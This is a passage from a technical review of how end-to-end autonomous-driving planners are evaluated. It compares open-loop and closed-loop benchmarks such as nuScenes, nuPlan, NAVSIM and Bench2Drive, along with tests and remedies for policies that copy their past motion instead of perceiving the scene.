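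Something similar happens with a newer type of model. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, which plans from one front-camera image and a text prompt containing its ego status and three seconds of history. Removing the image raised the nuScenes error from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6 percent, from 1.555 to 1.328. In one scenario with a stationary car in the road, the model slowed down with the image and kept going without it.

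So this model does use its camera, but the nuScenes error barely reflects that. The error also doesn't show how badly the model drives. Even with the image, the model crashed in 76.6 percent of the NeuroNCAP scenarios. He and colleagues tested only one model, and some of their other results are hard to interpret. For example, shuffling large blocks of the image improved the safety score by 8 percent.

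Testing a model with blank images does not quite meet the counterfactual criterion for copying, because nobody knows the correct plan for a car that suddenly loses its camera input. Continuing along the lane for a moment may be sensible.

### nuPlan: two scores for the same planner

nuPlan allows a direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop results because it combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. Planners receive an accurate map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the benchmark tests only planning, not perception.

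*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios, using two scores that run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers progress, comfort, speed limits and the time left before a collision, and usually drops to zero if the planner's car causes a crash or leaves the road. Depending on the version of the closed-loop test, other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

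Dauner and colleagues built two very different planners. PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centreline of the intended route and two seconds of the car's own motion, but nothing about other road users. PDM-Closed contains no learned parts. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000, which sets the acceleration to

$$a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^{*}/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

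Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how strongly the car accelerates. The car speeds up on a clear road until it approaches $v_0$, and brakes when the gap becomes too small. PDM-Closed uses this rule to generate 15 candidate plans with different target speeds and positions in the lane, simulates each one for four seconds and picks the best.

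| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned, no ego status) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it receives no information about traffic. It was among the worst at closed-loop driving. PDM-Closed drove best but had less than half of PDM-Open's open-loop score. Among the learned planners, PlanCNN drove best and had the lowest open-loop score. Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be because PlanCNN leaves out ego status, though it also differs from the others in design.

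PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a network to adjust the rest. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drives as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Letting the network adjust the whole plan raises the open-loop score slightly more, to 87, but lowers the closed-loop score in reactive traffic to 58.

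This mismatch has causes besides copying. In one scenario, IDM lost most of its open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, although it stayed safely on the road. The closed-loop scores may also be too favorable to the rule-based planners. The reactive traffic follows a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, says this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. That concern does not apply to replayed traffic, though, and the ranking there was almost the same. PDM-Closed may also benefit because it picks its plans by criteria close to the benchmark's.

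The mismatch affected an official ranking. The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. The organisers' Urban Driver entry scored 75 points overall and IDM 59, although IDM scored higher in both closed-loop tests.

### Current speed and past trajectory

The nuPlan results also help separate the effect of the car's current state from that of its past motion, two kinds of information often lumped together in the nuScenes debate. Dauner and colleagues trained a version of PDM-Open that received only the car's current state, without the centreline. It scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop with reactive traffic. Adding two seconds of history raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score to 38. Earlier studies of frame histories showed the same pattern.

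Neither version received information about other road users, so less attention to them cannot explain why the version with a history drove worse. The more likely cause is feedback. Dauner and colleagues show PDM-Open extending its own small errors until it leaves the road. Providing the centreline as well seems to prevent most of the damage. With it, adding the history left the score in reactive traffic at 54 and lowered the score in replayed traffic only from 53 to 50.

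A planner needs the current speed to judge stopping distance, and the car would also have this measurement on the road. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, notes criticism that ego status on nuScenes leaks the true velocity, but "leak" is the wrong word for such a measurement. The word fits the navigation command better, since the command depends on where the human's car went next. Current acceleration is in between, because it is a legitimate measurement but also reveals the driver's last action.

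How a planner learns affects whether ego status helps. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested this in closed loop on nuPlan with replayed traffic. For a transformer trained by behavioral cloning, adding ego status lowered the score from 61.25 to 54.76. For a simpler network trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop, it raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. When the simpler network was trained by cloning instead, ego status lowered its score by about a point. Ego-MLP's results therefore don't justify removing speed from every planner.

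### nuScenes results since 2025

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report L2 error on nuScenes, but many now handle ego status more carefully. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) and *GridDriver* (2026) test their models with and without it. *VLGA* (2026) reports results under both protocols and marks the planners that use ego status.

*BEVCast* (2026) has separate columns for ego status in the bird's-eye view and in the planner. With ego status in its bird's-eye view, BEVCast has an average error of 0.55 metres, the same as Li and colleagues' simple BEV-Planner had in 2023 without any ego status.

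*MOVER* (2026) uses the version whose planner doesn't directly receive ego status for its main result, because ego status can dominate the scores. That version's errors are 0.28 metres under one protocol and 0.55 metres under the other. The car's motion data still influence its bird's-eye view, as in the released versions of UniAD and VAD, so the result does not come from cameras alone.

The main results table in *CausalVAD*, however, does not mark which planners use ego status. Tang and colleagues describe their planner's error of 0.54 metres as the lowest of all the methods compared, but the same table lists the planner ORION at 0.34 metres.

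*BEVLM* (2026) lowers VAD's open-loop error from 0.82 to 0.74 metres, but it warns that open-loop evaluation is a poor measure of real-world performance and also tests its planners in NeuroNCAP. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, nuScenes is still the most commonly reported benchmark for the models the paper covers, although NAVSIM replaced it as the standard open-loop test from 2025 onward.

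## Tests that separate perceiving from copying

Extrapolation scores well on nuScenes because most of the scenes are easy and every plan starts from the human driver's motion. Researchers have since tried four ways to tell a policy that perceives from one that copies: removing the easy scenes, letting the policy drive, changing its destination and editing its camera images.

### Removing the easy scenes

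*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, built from nuPlan recordings. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its current speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, and human drivers scored 91. The researchers then removed every scene in which this car scored above 80, along with scenes in which the human scored below 80, partly to get rid of annotation errors. On the remaining scenes, the constant-velocity car scored 22 and human drivers scored 95.

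The planner receives sensor data and ego status from one recorded moment and outputs a path for the next four seconds, which it can't revise. A simulator moves the car along this path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The navigation command comes from the lane map, so it doesn't reveal where the human went next, as the nuScenes command does. The score, multiplied by 100, is

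$$\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC does if it leaves the road. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a safe planner could achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. The formula penalizes the inertia problem only lightly. A car that stays put when it should set off has an EP of 0, but it still gets 7/12, or 58 points, if everything else is 1.

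In 2024, a small network that received only velocity, acceleration and the command scored 65.6, while UniAD, which uses cameras, scored 83.4 and TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 84.0. The gap has since grown. The small network's leaderboard score is 66.4, while the camera-based planner in *DriveZero* (2026) scored 94.4, close to the human drivers' 94.8 on this test set. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls the test set largely saturated.

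Some camera-based planners score almost as well here without ego status. TransFuser scored 81.8 without speed and acceleration, and 83.3 to 84.4 in three runs with them. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), leaving out ego status lowered a planner's score only from 86.83 to 86.20. These results are good evidence against assuming that every planner given ego status depends on it, but they don't show how the versions that receive it use it.

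*NAVSIM*'s filter removes only scenes that a planner can solve by holding a constant velocity. If the human is already braking or turning, a planner can continue the manoeuvre for four seconds and score well. Because the planner plans only once, its input contains the human's past motion and never its own, so the feedback that makes copying dangerous cannot start. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that a high score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving. The original score also does not check whether the car obeys traffic lights.

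### Rare scenes from Waymo

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 segments of unusual driving, each 20 seconds long, including roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. The selection process kept about 0.03 percent of a sample of 6.4 million miles of driving. The planner receives images from eight cameras, a route command, and the car's positions, velocities and accelerations over the past four seconds, and plans the next five seconds.

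Human raters give three possible paths in each scene a score from 0 to 10. A plan close enough to one of these paths gets that path's rating $r$. Outside the tolerance, the rating shrinks to

$$r\times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where $d$ is the larger of the lengthwise and sideways errors, each divided by its tolerance. At 11 metres per second or more, the lengthwise tolerance is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. The final score averages the results at these two times and is never below 4.

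The choice of frame makes this test weaker at detecting copying than one might expect from its rare scenes. Xu and colleagues told raters to pick a frame in which the car had already started to respond, such as the first moment of braking, to avoid a bias from the motion history. As a result, the history given to the planner may already contain the start of the correct response.

Suppose a car travelling at 11 metres per second has begun to brake at 1 metre per second squared, and the top-rated path, with a score of 10, continues this braking. A plan that holds the current speed is 4.5 metres too far ahead after three seconds and 12.5 metres after five. If no other rated path is closer to it, that plan scores 4.7. A plan that extends the braking scores 10, even if the planner hasn't detected the reason for it.

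The published scores don't show how often this happens. The planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail all use cameras, so there is no camera-free score to compare them with. On an internal test set, giving a baseline model several cameras raised its score only from 7.22 to 7.30. Recent models also have similar scores. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports 7.96 on the validation scenes, against 7.91 for the best earlier planner. These numbers would be much more informative alongside the score of a model given only ego status.

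### Letting the policy drive

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes, five for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation. According to *iPad* (2025), each route is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. The car starts from a standstill, so the policy can't use its initial motion to infer what the expert would do. From then on, the policy's own actions determine what it sees.

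AD-MLP, the planner without cameras that had an error of 0.29 metres on nuScenes, completes none of these routes and has a driving score of 18 out of 100. Its open-loop error on Bench2Drive is also high, at 3.64 metres, even though that average covers only two seconds. On *DriveE2E* its error is 8.36 metres, compared with about one metre for UniAD and VAD.

Camera-based planners do much better. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of 72 percent and a driving score of 87, but notes that the routes are very short and that the test towns appear in training.

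AD-MLP's result shows that Bench2Drive catches a planner that has no camera input. A camera-based planner's failure is harder to interpret, because the planner may have copied its past motion, missed a pedestrian or steered badly. A policy that copies only in some situations may complete many routes, since each contains just one dangerous event.

### How far a planner gets without seeing traffic

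Löwens and colleagues measured how much scores on these benchmarks depend on seeing the current traffic. They took DrivoR, a camera-based planner, replaced its images of the current scene with stored image features from up to ten other drives within 20 metres of the same spot, and retrained it to use them. The stored features show the road layout and how crowded the place tends to be, but not which cars are there now or whether the light is red. The researchers also tested DrivoR with no visual information.

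The table gives scores out of 100, except for Bench2Drive, where it gives the percentage of routes completed. NAVSIM v2 adds reactive traffic and synthetic views from shifted positions. RealEngine is a photorealistic simulator that can run NAVSIM scenes in closed loop and insert extra road users.

| What DrivoR receives | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, extra road users |
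|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status and command | 72.9 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 55.1 | 39.2 |
| The same, with memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| The same, with cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 30.5 | 88.2 | 53.8 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, memories close almost the entire gap in score between a planner with no visual information and one with live cameras. A planner can therefore come close to the best published scores without detecting any cars or pedestrians. It does so partly by driving more slowly where traffic is usually dense. It also benefits from the human driver's reactions. Löwens and colleagues examined cases in which the planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light, and in most of them the car was already braking when the test began.

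This planner uses the road layout to decide how to continue, so it is not a pure copycat. Its score shows that NAVSIM gives few points for reacting to traffic, not that camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic. In the 5,409 scenes with a vehicle ahead, the camera version scored only 2.7 points more than the version with memories. A map had a similar but smaller effect, and a model given ego status and a detailed map scored 86.6 on NAVSIM v1.

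Memorised test locations are unlikely to explain why the camera-based planner does well. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

RealEngine can run the same scenes in open loop and closed loop. In open loop, the planner with memories scored 87.1, slightly above the 86.6 of the planner with cameras. In closed loop, it scored 16 points below the planner with cameras. After the first step in closed loop, the ego status no longer comes from the human, so it stops revealing what the human was about to do. The result fits the feedback account of copying well, though the comparison covers only 14 scenes.

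Memories were even less useful when RealEngine inserted extra road users. The planner with memories did worse than the one with no visual information, perhaps because it drove farther and met the new obstacles more often. There were only 21 of these tests.

A closed-loop test isn't enough to separate perceiving from copying if little happens on the route. In HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, the drives lasted up to 56 seconds but the routes were mostly straight, and the planner with memories scored 32.2 while the one with cameras scored 36.4. On Bench2Drive, the planner with memories completed all five routes in which another car merges onto a motorway, because it had learned to slow down at every merge.

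### Changing the goal

Each recording contains only one destination, and the driver's motion already suits it. Zhou and colleagues kept the surrounding scene and the first second of motion but changed the destination. They started with 3,888 Waymo recordings and used a search program to follow the lanes ahead and find other destinations the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. Each new destination was as far away as the original. This produced 9,096 combinations of scene and destination.

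MTR, the planner tested, was designed to predict how road users will move. It outputs six candidate paths with a probability for each. In closed-loop simulation, the car followed the most probable path, and then MTR planned again. The car came within two metres of the goal in 51 percent of the original scenarios but only 21 percent of the larger set.

But MTR never receives the goal. An excellent driver with no idea where to go would also miss most of the destinations. The larger set has on average 2.34 goals per recording, and a car that doesn't know the goal takes the same path each time. If MTR drove exactly as before, reaching 51.3 percent of the original goals and none of the new ones, its completion rate would be

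$$\frac{0.513\times 3888}{9096}\approx 0.219$$

The measured rate was 0.205. Almost the whole drop is therefore expected from any planner without a destination, whether or not it copies. The calculation assumes that the larger set includes the original goals, as the paper's description implies.

Zhou and colleagues recognised that the comparison was unfair and ran a second version that always followed the candidate path ending nearest the goal. Its completion rate was 0.31. This is better evidence because the goal now affects what the car does, but it is still ambiguous. The six candidates are predictions of what the driver will probably do, so they may not include a turn to which MTR assigns a low probability. MTR may have assigned the turn a low probability because of the car's past motion, which would be a form of copying, or because few drivers turn there.

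There is also no result for this second version on the original goals, so it isn't clear how much harder the new ones were. The failure categories don't settle the matter either, because "stuck" covers every car that doesn't reach its goal, crash or leave the road, including cars that drove safely past the turn. When Zhou and colleagues added a reinforcement learning component that did receive the goal, completion rose to 0.50, but the training had also changed.

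A fairer test gives the policy its goal as an input and changes only the goal. *Language2Drive* (2026) does this with written instructions. In scenes from Waymo's rare-scene dataset, it keeps the camera frames and four seconds of ego history fixed and changes the instruction, for example from stopping to going. A policy that only copied its past motion would produce the same path for both instructions. But a policy that obeys the instruction and ignores the traffic would pass, so the test measures whether past motion overrides the goal, not whether the policy perceives the scene.

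### Editing the scene

A more direct test of perception is to keep the car's motion and goal fixed and change what is on the road. Yang and colleagues did this by erasing pedestrians from real camera frames. The six policies they tested moved clearly away from the pedestrian in only 1.9 percent of the cases that called for it. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5 percent of the edited ones, so the edits mostly worked.

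They also measured how the six policies differed. The second column below compares each policy's planned distance with the distance the human drove. The third shows how much safer the plan became when the policy could see the pedestrian, on a scale from −1 to 1. The human drivers' actual paths scored 0.57. The last two columns rank the policies by their NAVSIM v2 scores in Singapore, first in all 783 scenes and then in the 246 with a pedestrian near the car's path.

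| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Benefit of seeing the pedestrian | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / erased (%) | Rank, all scenes | Rank, near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6 / 9.2 | 4 | 2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9 / 10.7 | 5 | 3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1 / 6.1 | 3 | 6 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5 / 36.6 | 6 | 4 |
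| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1 / 29.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 2 | 1 |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to whether a plan hit them. DiffusionDrive had few collisions largely because it planned to drive only half as far as the human. SimLingo planned to drive more than twice as far and had the most collisions. It learned to drive in CARLA, so real images were unfamiliar to it. A copycat that plans short paths would look safe in a test that only counted collisions.

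Leaderboard rank was a poor guide to behaviour near pedestrians. AutoVLA came first over all the scenes but fifth in those with a pedestrian nearby, and DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to last. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.09. Yang and colleagues also compared the rankings with how often each policy kept at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians in Singapore. The correlation was 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard and 0.43 for nuScenes error, though with only six policies, even 0.43 could easily arise by chance. Counting collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes frames did better, with a correlation of 0.81.

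The nuScenes error also hardly registers the hazard. Erasing the pedestrian changed it by at most 0.07 metres for any policy.

A policy can also respond to the wrong part of the scene. Darkening the images moved every plan further than erasing the pedestrian did, and it made DiffusionDrive plan to go 37 percent faster. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, found something similar in small vision-language models that were given videos of accidents and chose whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed. Hiding an object that had caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one.

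A driving model can respond well to what it sees. *Pictura* (2026) tested Alberti, a camera-only policy trained by self-play, by removing one nearby road user at a time from its input, and found that Alberti's braking decisions depended on what its cameras showed. Alberti also approached blind corners cautiously.

These edits show whether a policy responds to a hazard. Finding out what it relies on also requires changing the record of its past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) removed one input at a time from a planner that writes out its reasoning, using 120 driving clips. Removing the past motion changed how far the car planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in another 120 clips with roadworks, crowds of pedestrians and other unusual events. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

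This is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. Without its history, the planner may lack the car's current speed, which any sensible plan depends on. The same problem affects the earlier experiments that gave VAD a false speed. A better test would keep the current speed the same and change only how the car reached it.

### Describing the change in words

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the scene in words without altering the images. For example, a question might show a model a green light and ask what the car would do if the light were red. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and 1,000 reference paths for altered situations. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones.

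The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which is built on the same language model, scored 36.9 percent, and SimLingo scored 34.0 percent. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may partly explain the scores below chance.

Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers correlated only weakly (−0.1) with the error of the planned path. The four models that planned most accurately in the recorded scenes had at least twice the error when the question changed something that should affect the car's next move. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres, and ImpromptuVLA's from 1.27 to 5.69. Five models did better in the altered situations, but four of these had planned poorly in the recorded scenes and improved only by falling back on short, generic paths. Some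 models kept nearly the same plan, while others swerved wildly or stopped.

A plan that stays the same when the text changes looks like copying, but a better explanation may be that the model follows its camera over the text. If the text says that the light is red and the camera shows green, it will keep going. Chembu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can act on a description, which is a different skill from reacting to what it sees. A model that answers the questions well may still copy when it drives. In a single scene, they also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning with reasoning that called for different behaviour, and its planned path did not change.

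### A test protocol for one policy

These studies suggest a practical way to test a single policy, such as one that receives several camera frames and ego status. The tester collects a few hundred recorded moments in which a hazard has just become visible and the driver has not yet reacted. In one, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian has stepped into the road 25 metres ahead.

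The tester makes four versions of this moment, with the pedestrian either present or erased and the car having either held a steady 10 metres per second or slowed from 13 to 10 during the last second. The current speed and position are the same in all four, so a competent driver should do almost the same thing whichever way the car reached that speed. If the policy receives its history only as numbers, the tester can change those numbers. If it receives past frames, the tester needs a simulator or a 3D reconstruction to show the street from where the car would have been.

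The output to compare is the distance the policy plans to cover in the next three seconds. In an invented example, a car holding 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, and one braking from that speed at 3 metres per second squared covers 16.5 metres.

| Pedestrian | Recent motion | Attentive policy (m) | Copycat (m) | Policy that only follows the lane (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Steady | 18 | 30 | 30 |
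| Present | Slowing | 16.5 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Erased | Steady | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Erased | Slowing | 29 | 16.5 | 30 |

When the baseline is a scene with the pedestrian present and the car at a steady speed, the attentive policy has a $\Delta_{\text{scene}}$ of 12 metres and a $\Delta_{\text{motion}}$ of 1.5 metres. The copycat has 0 and 13.5, and the policy that only follows the lane has 0 for both. The lane-following policy is as dangerous to the pedestrian as the copycat, but it isn't copying, and a test that only erased the pedestrian would not distinguish them. Most real policies will fall between these cases.

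A test that removes a hazard from the input needs two controls. The tester should rerun the unedited input with different random seeds, because some planners give a slightly different path each time. The tester should also make an irrelevant edit of similar size, such as erasing a pedestrian on the far pavement. Removing the hazard should change the plan more than either control does, and the plan made with the hazard in view should be safer.

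Much of the editing can be automated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* describes a procedure in which a detector lists the objects in the front image, a vision-language model proposes one change from a fixed list, and an image generator makes the change. A separate detector should then check the result, and the edit must cover every frame and camera in which the hazard appears. Yang and colleagues estimate that establishing whether a policy responds to hazards at all takes between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy.

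The inertia problem needs a closed-loop test, since a car that has been standing still has only one possible recent motion. The tester stops the car at a red light in a simulator, turns the light green and waits. If the car doesn't move, the policy may be copying or may have failed to recognise the green light. To find out which, the tester applies the throttle for one second and then hands control back. The car will brake again if the policy has mistaken the light for red, and keep going if the policy is copying. The tester then repeats the push with the light left red. If the car drives through, the policy is following the car's own motion instead of the light.

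## Hiding past motion from the policy

A policy cannot copy past motion that it cannot recover from its inputs. Several remedies therefore limit what the policy can learn about the car's recent motion, without changing the recordings. But the frames and speed readings that reveal the last action also show things a driver needs, such as how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing, so each remedy may also remove information the policy needs.

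### Leaving out the history or the speed

The simplest remedy is to show the policy only one frame, as LeCun and colleagues did in 2005. This hides the last action, along with every other trace of movement. Wen and colleagues found in 2021 that this helped in CARLA only when the policy was also given the car's speed. Without it, the single-frame policy did far worse than the policy with a history.

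The robots that Wen and colleagues simulated in 2020 had no velocity reading either. HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored 820 when its policy received joint positions from two successive moments and −38 when the policy received them from only one. Removing the earlier positions prevented the policy from copying past motion, but it also left the policy unable to detect which way a leg was swinging.

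Keeping the speed reading leaves the inertia problem in place, but removing it badly hurts a policy that controls the pedals directly. Codevilla and colleagues included the speed because, without it, their model could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Removing the reading does less harm to a planner that outputs a path, such as PlanCNN on nuPlan.

Removing one input may only shift the copying to another. When Lee's drone policy no longer received its previous command, it copied its measured velocity instead.

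### Hiding the past in half of the examples

As a compromise, Bansal and colleagues erased the trail of the car's past positions in a random half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, leaving only its current position. In those examples, the network has to predict the expert's motion from other parts of its input, such as a stop sign. This is a form of dropout, which hides random parts of a network's inputs or features during training.

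Their policies did stop for stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues tested none without the dropout.

Wen and colleagues later tested dropout on the earlier camera frames in dense CARLA traffic. With a speed reading, the policies had a success rate of 34.0 percent with dropout and 33.0 percent without it. When they had no speed reading, the rates were 25.3 percent with dropout and 25.7 percent without it. Both differences are well within the spread between runs.

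The training loss suggests why dropout does so little. If the history is hidden with probability $p$, the average loss is

$$p\,L_{\text{hidden}}+(1-p)\,L_{\text{visible}}$$

A network can easily detect whether the history is missing, so it can learn to respond to the road scene when the history is hidden and copy when it is visible. In the earlier example of 600 frames with 3 changepoints, copying still has an error of only 0.005 on the visible examples, however many others are hidden. The history is always visible on the road, so dropout helps only if the features learned while it was hidden also influence what the policy does when it is visible.

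They seem to have some influence. Chuang and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 without giving any policy the car's speed, and recorded how each drive ended. The table gives results per 100 drives in dense traffic.

| What the policy received | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| History | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 ± 7.9 | 36.1 ± 14.5 |
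| History with dropout | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 ± 3.5 | 20.3 ± 5.6 |

With dropout, the car ran out of time less often but crashed more often, so it behaved more like the single-frame policy. The network apparently relied less on the history as a whole, including the part that shows whether a gap is closing.

On the simulated robots, dropout scored below plain cloning from histories in five of six tasks. Wen and colleagues point out that dropout was designed for a case where a single input holds the misleading information. In their tasks, a policy has to use many past measurements to work out the last action.

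One variant hides whole objects instead. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) first trains a network to sort the regions of an image into 512 codes, so that similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to share a code. While the policy trains, the method hides all regions with a randomly chosen code. The test used 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen as a number. On a scale where a human player scores 100 percent, the average score rose from 73.2 percent for plain cloning to 79.0 with ordinary dropout and 105.6 with object dropout. The median rose much less, from 44.1 to 51.2 percent.

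A number in the corner of a screen is easy to hide, but in a driving video the car's own motion shows in the shift of every kerb and building, so hiding one kind of object leaves the motion visible in the others. Object dropout may therefore help less in driving, although the paper also reports an improvement in CARLA.

### Predicting the speed from the image

The remedy that Codevilla and colleagues proposed for the inertia problem hides nothing. A shared network turns the camera image into features, which go to two outputs. The first combines them with the measured speed and the navigation command to set the controls. The second has to predict the car's speed from the image features alone. In the version that Chuang and colleagues used, the loss is

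$$0.95\,\lvert\hat a_t-a_t\rvert+0.05\,\lvert\hat v_t-v_t\rvert$$

where $\hat a_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the predicted action and speed.

From a still image, the network can only estimate how fast the expert usually drives in such a scene, which is close to zero behind a stopped car and 35 kilometres an hour on a clear, straight road. To do this, it needs features that represent free space, curves and traffic lights. If the light is green and the road is clear, these features indicate that the expert would usually be moving, even when the speedometer reads zero. The control output can use the same features, although it may still rely on the speedometer.

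The table shows the success rates in percent on the NoCrash benchmark.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | None | 92 | 97 |
| Familiar town and weather | Regular | 72 | 83 |
| Familiar town and weather | Dense | 28 | 42 |
| New town and weather | None | 66 | 90 |
| New town and weather | Regular | 54 | 56 |
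| New town and weather | Dense | 13 | 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues report a benefit of up to 14 points, but the gain on empty roads in the new town was 24 points. That gain is also the most convincing result, because success rates on empty roads varied little between training runs that differed only in their random seed, while those in dense traffic varied greatly.

Speed prediction did not eliminate the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars stop and stay stopped. In Chuang and colleagues' test, the policy that saw past frames timed out in 36 of 100 drives, even though it had also trained with speed prediction.

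Speed prediction might even encourage copying when the network sees several frames. The network can measure speed from the shift between frames, so training it to predict speed rewards features that describe the car's own motion. Wen et al. and Chuang et al. both used speed prediction in all their CARLA policies, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

### Removing the last action from the features

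In 2020, Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the expert's last action from the policy's internal features. They split the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observation history into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, learns to recover the expert's last action from the features, while the encoder learns to produce features that prevent this.

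To keep the adversary from ever recovering the last action, the encoder would have to discard information the decoder needs to predict the current one. In the 600-frame example, the two actions are equal on 597 frames, so features good enough to determine the current action also give the last action 99.5 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues solve this by giving the adversary the correct current action as an input. It can then predict that the last action was the same and be right on 597 frames, whatever the encoder does. The encoder's features can improve its predictions only at the three changepoints. On the first green frame, for instance, the current action is throttle and the last one was brake. Training penalises features that record that the car is stationary, because they reveal the last action. It does not penalise features that record the green light, since these only explain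 the throttle, which the adversary already has as an input.

In the language of information theory, the encoder maximises $H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t)$ instead of $H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the last action. The full objective of this target-conditioned adversary is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\bigr)$$

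The first term is the ordinary cloning error. The last is the adversary's error in recovering the last action, which $D$ reduces and $E$ increases. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a spread, the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution, and the penalty grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal. This penalizes any information passed to the decoder, whether or not it concerns the last action. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the last two terms.

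Conditioning on the current action does not protect all useful information. The car's current speed provides information about the last pedal input even when the current one is known, so training penalizes the encoder for keeping it. The encoder will keep the speed only if doing so improves the decoder's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

To check what remained, Wen and colleagues repeated their Hopper probe, the small network that recovers the last action from the features and the current action. Its error rose from 0.38 thousandths for the ordinary policy to 5.97 for a policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck. That is no better than the 5.00 from the current action alone, so the treated features gave the probe no usable extra information. (The probe's error varied by 1.32, enough to explain why it did slightly worse with the features than without them.)

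Adversarial training also removed information that helps the policy match the expert. The error in predicting Hopper's next action rose from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths, and to 14.62 thousandths when the adversary did not receive the current action. Giving the adversary the current action therefore preserved some of the useful information, though far from all of it. Despite the larger error, the robot performed better than before.

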